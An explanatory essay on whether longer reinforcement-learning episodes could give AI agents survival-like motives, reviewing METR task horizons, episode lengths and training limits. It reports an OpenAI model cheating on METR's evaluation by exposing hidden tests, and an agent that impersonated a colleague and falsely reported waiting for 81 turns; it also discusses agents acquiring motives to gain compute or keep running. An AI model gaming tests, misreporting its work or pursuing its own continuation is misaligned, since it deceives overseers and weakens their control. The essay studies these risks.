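# Whether longer training episodes will make AI training resemble lifelong survival

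## Training episodes and lifelong survival: the two things compared

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring procedure rates the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make well-rated behaviour more likely. AI developers now apply it to language models, which are programs that generate text a fragment at a time. They use it to turn these models into agents, which search files, run commands and edit documents over many steps to finish a task. Training is divided into episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to a graded end. The training software then restores the starting state for the next attempt.

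An animal has only one life and has to live with the results of whatever it did earlier. As developers give AI agents longer tasks, training episodes get longer too. A long enough episode starts to look a little like a life, because the agent works for hours or days, has to deal with its own earlier mistakes and has a future to prepare for. It matters whether the likeness goes any deeper, because many human and animal motives seem to come from the need to stay alive.

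### How an episode trains an agent

A coding task shows the parts of a training episode. Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, automatically converted a certain kind of array into a special wrapper type when a user added it to a table. An issue in the project discussed phasing this out, first with a warning and later with a new default. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA and Tsinghua University on training coding agents, uses this issue as a test case. The training used 4,518 other tasks of the same form, so the Astropy issue can stand in for any of them.

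The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project's code, called the repository. Everything it then does is an action. The smallest action is producing the next token, a word or piece of a word, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action this way. A string of tokens can also form a command that changes something outside the model. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with older language-model training, in which the episode ended after one response. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Here the policy is the language model, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the probabilities.

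The agent might search for the wrapper's name, read the table code, change a few lines, run some tests, and revise after one fails. Liufu and colleagues allow at most 100 such interactions and 1,800 seconds per attempt. The agent then submits its patch (the set of edits), and a test suite checks whether the patch fixes the reported problem and whether it breaks anything that used to work. The reward is 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails. This is called an outcome reward because it scores the whole episode with one number, without separately rewarding a good search at step 4 or penalizing a bad edit at step 60. The full record of what the agent did and saw is called a rollout.

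A single score is weak evidence of how good an attempt was, since a pass might only reflect an easy task. The training software therefore runs several attempts, called rollouts, at the same task from the same starting state and compares them. In the baseline method that Liufu and colleagues use, each update of the weights draws on 8 rollouts for each of 16 tasks, or 128 in all. For each rollout, the algorithm takes the score, subtracts the average score of the other seven, and divides by the standard deviation of those seven. If two of the eight Astropy rollouts pass, each passing rollout gets a value of about +2.3 and each failing one about −0.6. The algorithm then shifts the weights to make the tokens in the passing rollouts more likely and those in the failing rollouts less likely.

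Except for malformed commands, every token in a rollout gets the same credit, whether it belongs to a good move or a bad one. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which also concerns coding agents, uses the same rule and notes that if all the attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The method works, though it sounds crude. In the experiments by Liufu and colleagues, the baseline method raised a small model's first-attempt success on 500 test tasks from 27.9% to 38.9%.

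The software then discards the edited repository and restores the original. Liufu and colleagues explain that stray files, running processes and tool state would otherwise leak from one attempt into the next. The agent also loses its working memory, so the next attempt normally starts from the issue text with no record of the last one. Their own method relaxes this slightly by giving the agent a second attempt after a failure, in a clean repository but with the failed patch and error messages available. Apart from information of that kind, only the change in the weights lasts from one episode to the next.

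Failure does little harm under these conditions, and up to a point it is useful. Six broken copies of Astropy use some computing time, but without them there would be nothing to compare the two working copies with.

### How far ahead the reward reaches

An agent's training objective also settles how much the future counts. The standard quantity is the return, the sum of all rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards scaled down:

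Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here R is the reward at each step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. If γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 further steps counts for about 37% of its full value, and one that arrives after 500 counts for less than 1%. The weights in the sum add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 in this case. This figure, called the effective horizon, is a rough measure of how far ahead consequences still matter. The horizon can't extend past the end of the episode, since no reward arrives after that.

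The discount can make the effective horizon far shorter than the episode. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI trained agents to play a team video game in which a match could last tens of thousands of steps, each covering 0.133 seconds of game time. The agents trained with γ = 0.9993, which gave a horizon of about 180 seconds, or some 1,350 steps. A reward late in a match therefore had almost no effect on the value training assigned to an opening move. When the researchers continued training a skilled agent with longer horizons, its win rate kept rising up to the longest horizon they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though with diminishing returns.

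Language-model training mostly does without the discount. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1, and *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) gives the same value as typical for training with a single reward at the end. If the only reward is R at the final step T, the return from any earlier step t is γ^(T−t−1) × R. With γ = 1, that is R, however long the episode. In the Astropy case, the search at step 4 and the last edit at step 97 both have a return of 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails. The effective horizon set by the discount, 1/(1−γ), grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so with γ = 1 only the end of the episode limits the horizon.

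The horizon is odd because it gives full weight to everything up to the test result and none to anything later. A patch that passes the tests has a return of 1 even if it makes the table code very hard to maintain for years.

Some papers do discount later rewards. Zhang and colleagues write the general objective for agents with a discount factor γ below 1, and *IterResearch* (2025) trains a research agent with γ = 0.995. That value implies a horizon of about 200 steps, but the paper's own illustration compares rollouts of 5 and 20 steps. Both end long before that horizon, so the discount mainly rewards speed. At step 3, eventual success counts for 0.99 in the shorter rollout and 0.918 in the longer one.

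In the usual undiscounted case, then, each step added to an episode adds one to the effective horizon, with no change to the algorithm. This is why episode length is relevant to survival. If Liufu and colleagues raised their limit from 100 interactions to 10,000, the first command would be evaluated on outcomes up to a hundred times further away. Identifying which of the 10,000 commands had affected those outcomes would be a separate problem.

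### One life, with no second attempt

*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) compares training with and without episodes, using the example of a simulated hunter that has to pick up an axe and catch a deer. With episodes, the hunter can repeat the same hunt from the same position, whereas without them it has to learn within a single lifetime. In one version of the task, some of the deer are docile and walk towards the hunter. Once the hunter has eaten those, only the deer that run away are left, whereas a reset would bring the docile ones back.

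Most of what an animal does has lasting effects. Food that it eats from its store today is gone tomorrow, an injury slows it down for weeks, and a burrow dug in spring is still there in autumn. Some changes cannot be undone, which is already a problem for engineers who train physical robots. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) mention a robot that breaks the glasses it is learning to clean. In research on reset-free learning, the software almost never restores what past actions have changed. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, motivate this research by the way humans and animals learn. But a bad enough mistake kills an animal, whereas a robot stuck in a corner is still running.

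An animal's body contains quantities, such as temperature, water and energy, that must stay within limits. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* describes homeostasis as the control of key internal states within a narrow range, which keeps the body working. These quantities drift if the animal does nothing, because it burns energy and loses water even at rest, so it has to keep acting to hold them steady.

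Together, these conditions make up a survival environment, in which an agent must keep certain variables within bounds to go on acting and cannot start again after failure. The definition does not mention reward because, as *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) points out, the environment does not contain any from a biological perspective.

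A coding agent also has limited resources, which in Liufu and colleagues' set-up are 100 interactions, half an hour and about 65,000 tokens of working context. But an agent that exhausts one of them loses at most the reward for that attempt, and the same model starts the next task with all three restored.

The animal's horizon also differs in that the animal can change it. Suppose the animal has a constant one-in-a-thousand risk of dying each day. The chance that it is alive to enjoy a benefit k days from now is 0.999 to the power k, so the expected value of distant benefits shrinks exactly as it would under a discount factor of 0.999, and the effective horizon is about 1,000 days. The animal lengthens that horizon by eating, hiding and healing. A coding agent can finish early, but nothing it does to the Astropy repository will give it more than its 1,800 seconds.

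### From survival to motives

Behavioural researchers have long connected what animals want with what keeps them alive. According to the nutritional-behaviour study, classical theories of motivation treat homeostasis as the origin of motivated behaviour, with hunger as the obvious example. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define primary rewards as outcomes that meet a physiological need, and prove within their model that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective.

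A motive in this sense is a lasting tendency to pursue some kind of outcome across many situations, including ones where the current task does not call for it. If survival conditions gave animals such motives, training that came to resemble survival might give them to AI agents too. An agent that fixed the Astropy table because it had learned to fix bugs would be much easier to manage than one that also wanted, whatever its task, to gain spare computing power or to keep running.

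Laid out in full, the reasoning from long episodes to animal-like motives has four premises:

1. Training episodes will keep getting longer.
2. Long episodes come to lack resets, in the sense that matters.
3. Such episodes reward resource carryover, self-maintenance and long-range planning.
4. Those pressures produce motives like those of animals.

This reconstruction is meant to give each step its most reasonable reading. The premise about length is a forecast of what developers will do and does not yet concern animals.

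The premise about resets needs the words "in the sense that matters" because the software may restore everything when an episode ends, whether the episode lasted half an hour or a month. According to the argument, this makes no difference to an agent in the middle of a month-long job. If it deletes the only copy of a file on the second day, the file is still missing on the twentieth. Like the hunter, the agent gets no reset in time to undo any consequence that falls inside the episode. Some researchers would like to remove the boundaries between episodes altogether. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* reports that David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, expect agents to learn from a continuous stream of experience over a long time-scale, as humans do, rather than from disconnected episodes. That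 would remove resets directly. The argument from length claims that developers could unintentionally get much the same result by lengthening their existing episodes.

The next premise concerns what earns reward in such an episode. It combines three things that might appear at different episode lengths, or one without the others. Resource carryover means that gains, losses and tools persist, so earlier choices limit or widen later ones. If an agent spends 30 of its 100 interactions writing a helper script, it has 70 left in which the script can make up for the time spent writing it; with 10,000 interactions, it would have 9,970. Self-maintenance is action that keeps the agent able to continue, such as freeing disk space before the disk fills up, as distinct from action on its task. Planning pressure is the degree to which training rewards an agent for accepting a loss now for a distant benefit.

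The last premise moves from behaviour to motive and is the most demanding. An agent could learn to free disk space because doing so helps its current task, yet have no tendency to do it when it doesn't help. For the argument to work, training has to leave a more general tendency in the weights, one that shows up in new tasks and persists where it earns no reward. Animals plainly have such tendencies, although many of them come from evolution, which worked across many lives rather than within one.

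## How long tasks, runs and training episodes have become

The argument that longer training episodes will give AI animal-like motives begins with a forecast that episodes will keep getting longer. A well-known chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. METR estimates that the best model of early 2023 could complete tasks of about four minutes, and that by the spring of 2026 the figure had reached at least 16 hours. The chart isn't direct evidence that training episodes are getting longer, because METR tested finished models, not their training. It also doesn't show how long the agents themselves worked.

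### Four measures of length

People call a task long for at least four reasons. It may take a skilled person many hours, take an agent a long time in real time, require many steps or tokens, or cover a long period of simulated time. These measures can differ enormously for the same task.

Rayan Garg runs Theta Software, which builds training environments for agents. In *Rethinking Environments for Long Horizon Work*, Garg (2026) gives the example of a financial analyst who has to change the colours throughout a large Excel workbook. Doing this by hand could take days, but an agent can write a short script that replaces the colours in every cell. If the analyst needs two working days and the agent needs ten minutes, the task is almost a hundred times longer when measured by the analyst's time than by the agent's.

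Agents don't shorten most tasks that much. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. They write code faster. They also take fewer actions, because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

Simulated time is even less tied to the clock, because the designer of the simulation decides how much of it passes with each action. For example, the benchmark Vending-Bench 2 has an agent run a business for a simulated year. The real time this takes depends on how often the agent acts. In the coding set-up of Liufu and colleagues, the limit of 100 interactions in 1,800 seconds allows 18 seconds for each. At that pace, an agent that issues one command per simulated day would finish the year in 1 hour and 50 minutes. An agent that issues ten commands a day would make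 ten times as many decisions in the same simulated year and need about 18 hours.

Counting steps or tokens measures an agent's activity more directly, but a high count may only mean that something went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where to find some code. It renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, but the agent never obtained the code. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. Some models also use far more tokens than others for the same work, so Garg's talk treats token counts as comparable only when the model and the software around it stay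 the same.

Benchmarks can also be long in different ways. Wang and colleagues contrast the original Vending-Bench, whose runs exceed 20 million tokens but involve simple decisions, with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks with time limits of up to eight hours.

These lengths are all distinct from a model's context window, which is the amount of text it can read at once. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that researchers routinely mix up the number of steps a task needs, the size of the context window, and whether a system retains information between steps or sessions. An agent can finish a very long task with a short window if the surrounding software keeps summarising its earlier work (compaction). A model with a very large window may still start every session without any information from the last one.

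The number of steps is usually the most informative measure for the comparison with survival, because the effective horizon is a count of steps and an agent can only respond to an earlier mistake by taking another step. Clock time also matters when things change without the agent acting, as when a password expires. Human working time, the measure people quote most often, has no direct connection to either.

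### How METR measures a task horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed human working time as a common scale for AI ability. Its measure, the 50% task horizon, is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR mostly uses software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can score. It hires contractors to do these tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally receive the same instructions and tools as the agents. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. This average multiplies the times instead of adding them, so one very slow person has less influence. If one contractor needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four hours, whereas the ordinary average is five. Where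 METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own checks of the task.

METR builds each agent by combining a model with software that gives it tools, then runs the agent six times independently on each task, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and change the scores where necessary.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. Because it works with the logarithm of human time, the curve treats a step from one hour to two like a step from four hours to eight. We can write it as

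p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, t/h is 1 and the probability is one half. For the 80% horizon, (t/h)^β has to be one quarter, so the task must be shorter than h by a factor of 4^(1/β).

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would then have an 80% horizon of one hour. On this curve, it would have an 88% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 12% chance of completing a 50-hour task.

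A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of that length, and its success on individual tasks can vary widely. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original test. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

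The human times are also for people new to the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. It expects that someone who already knows the code would often be faster. METR also wants each task to be a connected piece of work, so it would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A multi-hour task might involve debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes another fault.

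### How fast the horizon has grown

The table shows some of METR's estimates. Each date is when METR added the model to its chart, except for GPT-4, which is listed by its release date. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, makes the Claude models.

| Model | Date | 50% task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours |
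| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figure for GPT-5 is higher than the 2 hours and 17 minutes above because METR changed the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and those that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and that for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

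Other estimates of the doubling time vary. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which multiplies it by a little over three each year. A doubling time of 131 days multiplies it by about seven each year. For the period since 2024 alone, METR gives 89 days, or a factor of about 17 a year. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a factor of about ten a year, compared with about three before 2024. These estimates cover different years, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but extending them a few years ahead gives very different results.

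The same post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. The reasoning is presumably that developers could increase spending on this training very quickly only while it was a small part of the budget. If so, part of the recent acceleration came from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. The correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 14 hours and 30 minutes to about 12 hours. The table's values for models before Opus 4.6 date from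 January, before the correction, so those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat too high.

A small change in the statistics has such a large effect because METR's test has few tasks long enough for the strongest models to fail. METR needs enough of these failures to estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so the result of "at least 16 hours" reflects the limits of the test as much as the model's ability.

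Cheating made time horizons harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

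Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update for METR on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take humans far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the results useful.

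Outside researchers have also reanalyzed the older data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether equal multiples of human time are equally hard for AI. He analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. Some of the growth after GPT-4 may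 therefore have been relatively easy to achieve.

Performance on actual company work is lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. This would put the 50% horizon at around two or three hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates an even shorter horizon for 80% success, at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and about nine minutes for Google. He contrasts these with estimates based on METR's scale that are 33 and 41 times as long.

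Some of that gap comes from differences between the people being timed. Naam notes that an expert in the field might do a task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, so an hour of company work can be a bigger job than an hour on METR's scale. But he is right that the gap is larger than tenfold, and METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. The cleaner tasks may be the better guide to training, because reinforcement learning needs results that somebody can score, and METR selects tasks that have them.

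### What developers publish about training episodes

Training episodes were very short at first, each consisting of a single response. This was largely true of the reasoning models of 2024, since developers trained them on maths and programming problems with checkable answers. The model might write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, but it changed nothing outside its own text and didn't have to react to anything that happened while it worked.

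Tools made episodes longer and gave the agent an environment. Published episodes range from a single answer to part of a working day. In 2026, Liufu and colleagues set limits of 100 interactions, half an hour and about 65,000 tokens, which fall in the middle of that range. The KLong project, which studied longer training, used a limit of six hours.

These numbers are limits, and an agent that finishes or gives up early has a shorter episode. If most attempts at a task end within ten minutes, raising the limit from half an hour to six hours changes very little. We would need the distribution of actual run lengths, preferably in steps as well as minutes, to know the time horizon an agent was trained over.

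Episodes of hundreds of steps are not unusual by the standards of older reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Dota 2 agents took tens of thousands of steps in a long match, but each step was a tiny decision, while one command from a coding agent may run an entire test suite. Which episode is longer therefore depends on what we count. If we count every token as an action, as Yang and colleagues do, the coding agent's 65,000 tokens are on a similar scale to the steps in a long Dota match.

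The companies that train the most capable models rarely disclose how long their training episodes are. The detailed figures above come mostly from research papers, often about smaller models, and the largest companies may train differently. They might use much longer episodes, or they might find that moderately long ones work well enough.

AI developers have commercial reasons to keep the details of their training private. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information could help other developers move faster. The evidence concerned the pace of research in general, but the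 same reasoning would apply to the details of a successful training method.

Companies that sell training environments publish a little more. Theta Software reports that its finance tasks take a person 15 hours on average, based on a sample of 50. This suggests some demand for training tasks that would take a person two working days. But the figure is again in human time, and the recoloured workbook example came from the same company's talk. An agent could take an afternoon or a few minutes to do a 15-hour finance task, depending on how much of the work it can script.

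Reports of agents working for days in ordinary use don't show how long training episodes are either. Chen and colleagues distinguish an episode from a session, a continuous period of interaction with a user. A session may contain many episodes, and if the system saves its state, one episode may span several sessions. A developer could train a model entirely on half-hour attempts and then sell it as an assistant that works through a list of jobs all week.

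### From task horizons to training episodes

There is a decent argument for using the task horizon as a substitute for the scarce direct evidence. Liufu and colleagues compare eight attempts at each task, and the model learns nothing if all of them pass or all fail. A task is therefore useful for training only when the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

METR's curve, with the β of 0.86 from before, implies that a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed about 72% of the time on a task that takes a person 20 minutes. Eight independent attempts would all pass in about 7% of cases, so the model would nearly always learn something from the task. A model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed about 97% of the time, and all eight attempts would pass in about three-quarters of cases, so most of the computing time spent on that task would be wasted.

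The real waste is probably greater, because attempts at the same task are not independent. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so the other two-thirds would have taught it little or nothing even though they were the right length. As models improve, developers have to keep replacing their training tasks with harder ones. According to METR's evidence, harder tasks tend to take people longer. I think this is the best reason to believe that the task horizon and the length of training tasks grow together.

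However, it supports a weaker conclusion than the survival argument needs. It implies that training tasks will get longer, measured by the time a person would need to do them, but the agent's own runs may not grow in proportion. Suppose a developer replaces one-hour tasks with 16-hour tasks while the model's speed rises from twice human speed to eight times human speed. The typical run then goes from half an hour to two hours, a factor of four instead of 16. Better models also tend to need fewer attempts at each part of a job, so the number of steps may also grow more slowly than task length.

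Developers can also make a task harder without making it longer. One way Garg mentions in the talk is to have the agent combine information from several outside systems. Another is to leave the instructions incomplete so that the agent has to find out what is required. Either change could reduce the agent's passes from eight out of eight to four out of eight, even though it still finishes in the same half hour.

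The task horizon can also rise without any change in training. According to Chen and colleagues, the software that runs a model's tools and manages its memory is often a bigger limit on the length of tasks an agent can complete than the model itself. The same model completes measurably longer tasks with better software. A company could therefore gain several hours on METR's scale by improving compaction, for instance, without running longer episodes. An agent also isn't necessarily limited to tasks as long as those it practised on. If it has learned to check its work and recover from errors in half-hour episodes, some of that skill should carry over to a day-long task, although we can't tell from the horizon how much.

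The rise from four minutes to 16 hours, a factor of 240, is strong evidence that models can now do much harder work than in 2023, at least when a program can check the result. It is moderate evidence for the forecast that training tasks are getting longer in human terms. It doesn't show that episodes have also become 240 times longer, since one episode limit can be six hours and another 100 interactions in the same year, and the companies with the most capable models mostly don't publish their limits.

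A long episode may consist of short pieces. Garg warns that a designer can lengthen a run by adding unrelated tasks. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, but a training environment could present them as one episode with a single score at the end. With no discount, the effective horizon of the first answer would then span all the other problems, even though solving the first problem well or badly would not change how hard the last one was. An animal that eats its winter stores in October, by contrast, makes the rest of the winter harder to survive.

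## What limits the length of a training episode

METR's trend shows agents completing longer and longer tasks. Training episodes of the same length are possible but costly. As an episode grows, the reward arrives later and less often, it covers more decisions, and expensive computers spend more time waiting for it. Developers often reduce the cost by having the agent learn from something shorter than the whole task.

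### Rare success and vague feedback

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. Its chance of success is 0.99 to the power of the number of steps, which is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. To have a 50% chance of completing 1,000 steps, it would need to get each step right 99.93% of the time.

Such low success rates leave the model almost nothing to learn from. In the set-up of Liufu and colleagues, about 97% of groups of eight attempts would include at least one success with 100 steps, but only about one group in 2,900 would with 1,000 steps. At 16 groups per update, the model would go through about 180 updates on average before it had a successful attempt to imitate.

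This calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because an agent can recover from most mistakes. A coding agent that breaks a test can usually see the error message and fix the code. But the calculation can also be too optimistic, because it treats mistakes as independent. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) tested a small language model on chains of primary-school maths problems in which each answer feeds into the next problem. The model solved 83% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it should have solved about 69% of two-problem chains and 57% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35% and 20%. The researchers think chains require skills that single problems don't teach, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

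Even a successful attempt provides little information about which decisions made it succeed. This credit assignment problem gets worse with length because a single outcome reward has to supervise more turns (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Credit*). If only one of an agent's 100 commands determined whether its patch passed, the standard update still reinforces the other 99. Their effects on the weights are essentially noise, which cancels out only over many rollouts.

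Researchers call the size of this noise the gradient variance. The gradient is the direction in which an update moves the weights. If the effects of different commands are roughly independent, the variance grows in proportion to the number of commands. Identifying one decisive command among 10,000 as clearly as in the 100-command episode would then take about 100 times as many rollouts.

Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so it isn't obvious whether length itself makes training unstable. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* by building tasks that had the same rules and required the same kind of reasoning, but differed in how many actions they took. Increasing the length alone made training severely unstable. They attribute this to credit assignment and to the difficulty of finding a successful sequence of actions.

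### Waiting for the result

In the simplest arrangement, the system finishes a whole batch of rollouts before it updates the model. If a rollout takes a week, the hardware that does the updating is idle for a week. A common remedy is to start updating the model on finished rollouts while others are still running. Chengxi Taylor, a co-founder of the reinforcement learning company General Reasoning, describes this method in AI Engineer's conference talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026).

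The drawback is that the slower rollouts come from an older version of the model. This delay is called policy lag, and we can count it in updates. A long lag makes the data less useful, because the current model may no longer make the mistakes in an old rollout and may make new ones. According to Taylor, General Reasoning has found that a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable.

If episodes last a week, that limit allows only eight updates to the model before an episode ends, or about 416 a year. With half-hour episodes, it allows 384 a day. Motwani and colleagues used 1,000 updates in their main experiment with a small model, which would take 2.4 years at eight updates a week.

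Buying more computers doesn't directly solve this problem. A company could run 10,000 week-long episodes at once to make each update more reliable, but it would still get only eight updates a week. It could also make the updates smaller, so that the model changes less during an episode and a longer lag does less harm, but each update would then improve the model less.

The limit of eight comes from one company's experience, and other methods may tolerate more. It also applies to clock time, not the time a person would need. If an agent does a person's week of work in four hours, the limit allows 48 updates a day. Policy lag therefore restricts training most on tasks the agent can't speed up, such as those that involve waiting for experiments to finish or people to reply.

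### An attempt to train on half-day tasks

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran into several of these problems in *KLong*, when they trained an agent to reproduce machine-learning research. The agent reads a paper, writes code to replicate its results and runs the experiments, without access to the original code. Another language model grades the replication against a detailed list of criteria. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, and the researchers considered reinforcement learning on complete attempts infeasible.

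After basic training in skills such as coding and search, the researchers' model first learned to imitate thousands of long rollouts by a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These rollouts were too long for the model's context window, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces and put the task description and the agent's reading of the paper at the start of each piece. The model could then learn from the late stages of a project without having the whole project in its context.

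Reinforcement learning followed in stages, with a time limit of two hours, then four, then six. When time ran out, the software stopped the agent and the grader scored whatever code it had written. The researchers again split each rollout to fit the context window. The table shows average scores on PaperBench, a set of 20 papers to reproduce, scored out of 100.

| Training completed | PaperBench score | Gain over previous row |
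|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 38.63 | |
| Imitation of long rollouts | 55.92 | 17.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.29 | 1.37 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.65 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.59 | 3.94 |

The scores rise with the time limit, and Liu and colleagues conclude that longer episodes help the agent deal with delayed rewards. But each stage continues from the one before, so the model with the six-hour limit has also had the most training. To find out how much of the gain comes from episode length, we would need to compare that model with one that received the same amount of training with the two-hour limit throughout.

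Imitating another model also contributed far more than reinforcement learning, both to KLong's score and to how long it worked. Imitation raised the average run from 1.5 hours to 8.9 hours and from 115 turns to 733. The time limits in the reinforcement learning that followed were all shorter than this, so its rewards never covered more than the first six hours of a run. These results fit poorly with the survival argument, which expects long episodes to shape an agent's behaviour through rewards.

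As in any episode, consequences after the time limit didn't affect the reward, so a decision in the second hour wasn't penalized for problems it would have caused in the eighth. The researchers got a useful signal from unfinished work only because their grader gave partial credit. If the grader had passed only complete replications, most attempts that ran out of time would presumably have scored zero.

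With a shared time limit, most rollouts also started and stopped together, so the grader received a lot of work at once while the machines that had been running the agents sat idle. Liu and colleagues used these machines to start rollouts for the next round of training, and the software continued any that were unfinished when that round began. These partial rollouts keep the hardware busy, but a rollout that spans several rounds may contain actions from several versions of the model.

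The benefits outside research tasks were small. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation raised the number of solved problems from 304 to 314 out of 500 on a coding benchmark and from 7 to 8 out of 48 on a set of hard command-line tasks. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. KLong is good evidence that developers can train on episodes of several hours, but rather weak evidence that this helps much.

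### Making long episodes easier to learn from

KLong's increasing time limits are a curriculum, which starts with short episodes and lengthens them as the model improves. Motwani and colleagues tested this idea more directly with their chained maths problems. A curriculum that went from single problems to chains of five raised the model's success on five-problem chains from 3.57% to 9.82%. With the same computing power, training only on five-problem chains lowered success from 3.57% to 1.49%, and training on a random mixture of lengths lowered it to zero.

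Motwani and colleagues also explain the advantage with a mathematical model, in which the quality of an update depends on the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the AI initially gets each step right half the time, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds on a ten-step task, and about one in a million succeeds on a 20-step task. The number of attempts needed for a good update therefore grows exponentially with the length of the task.

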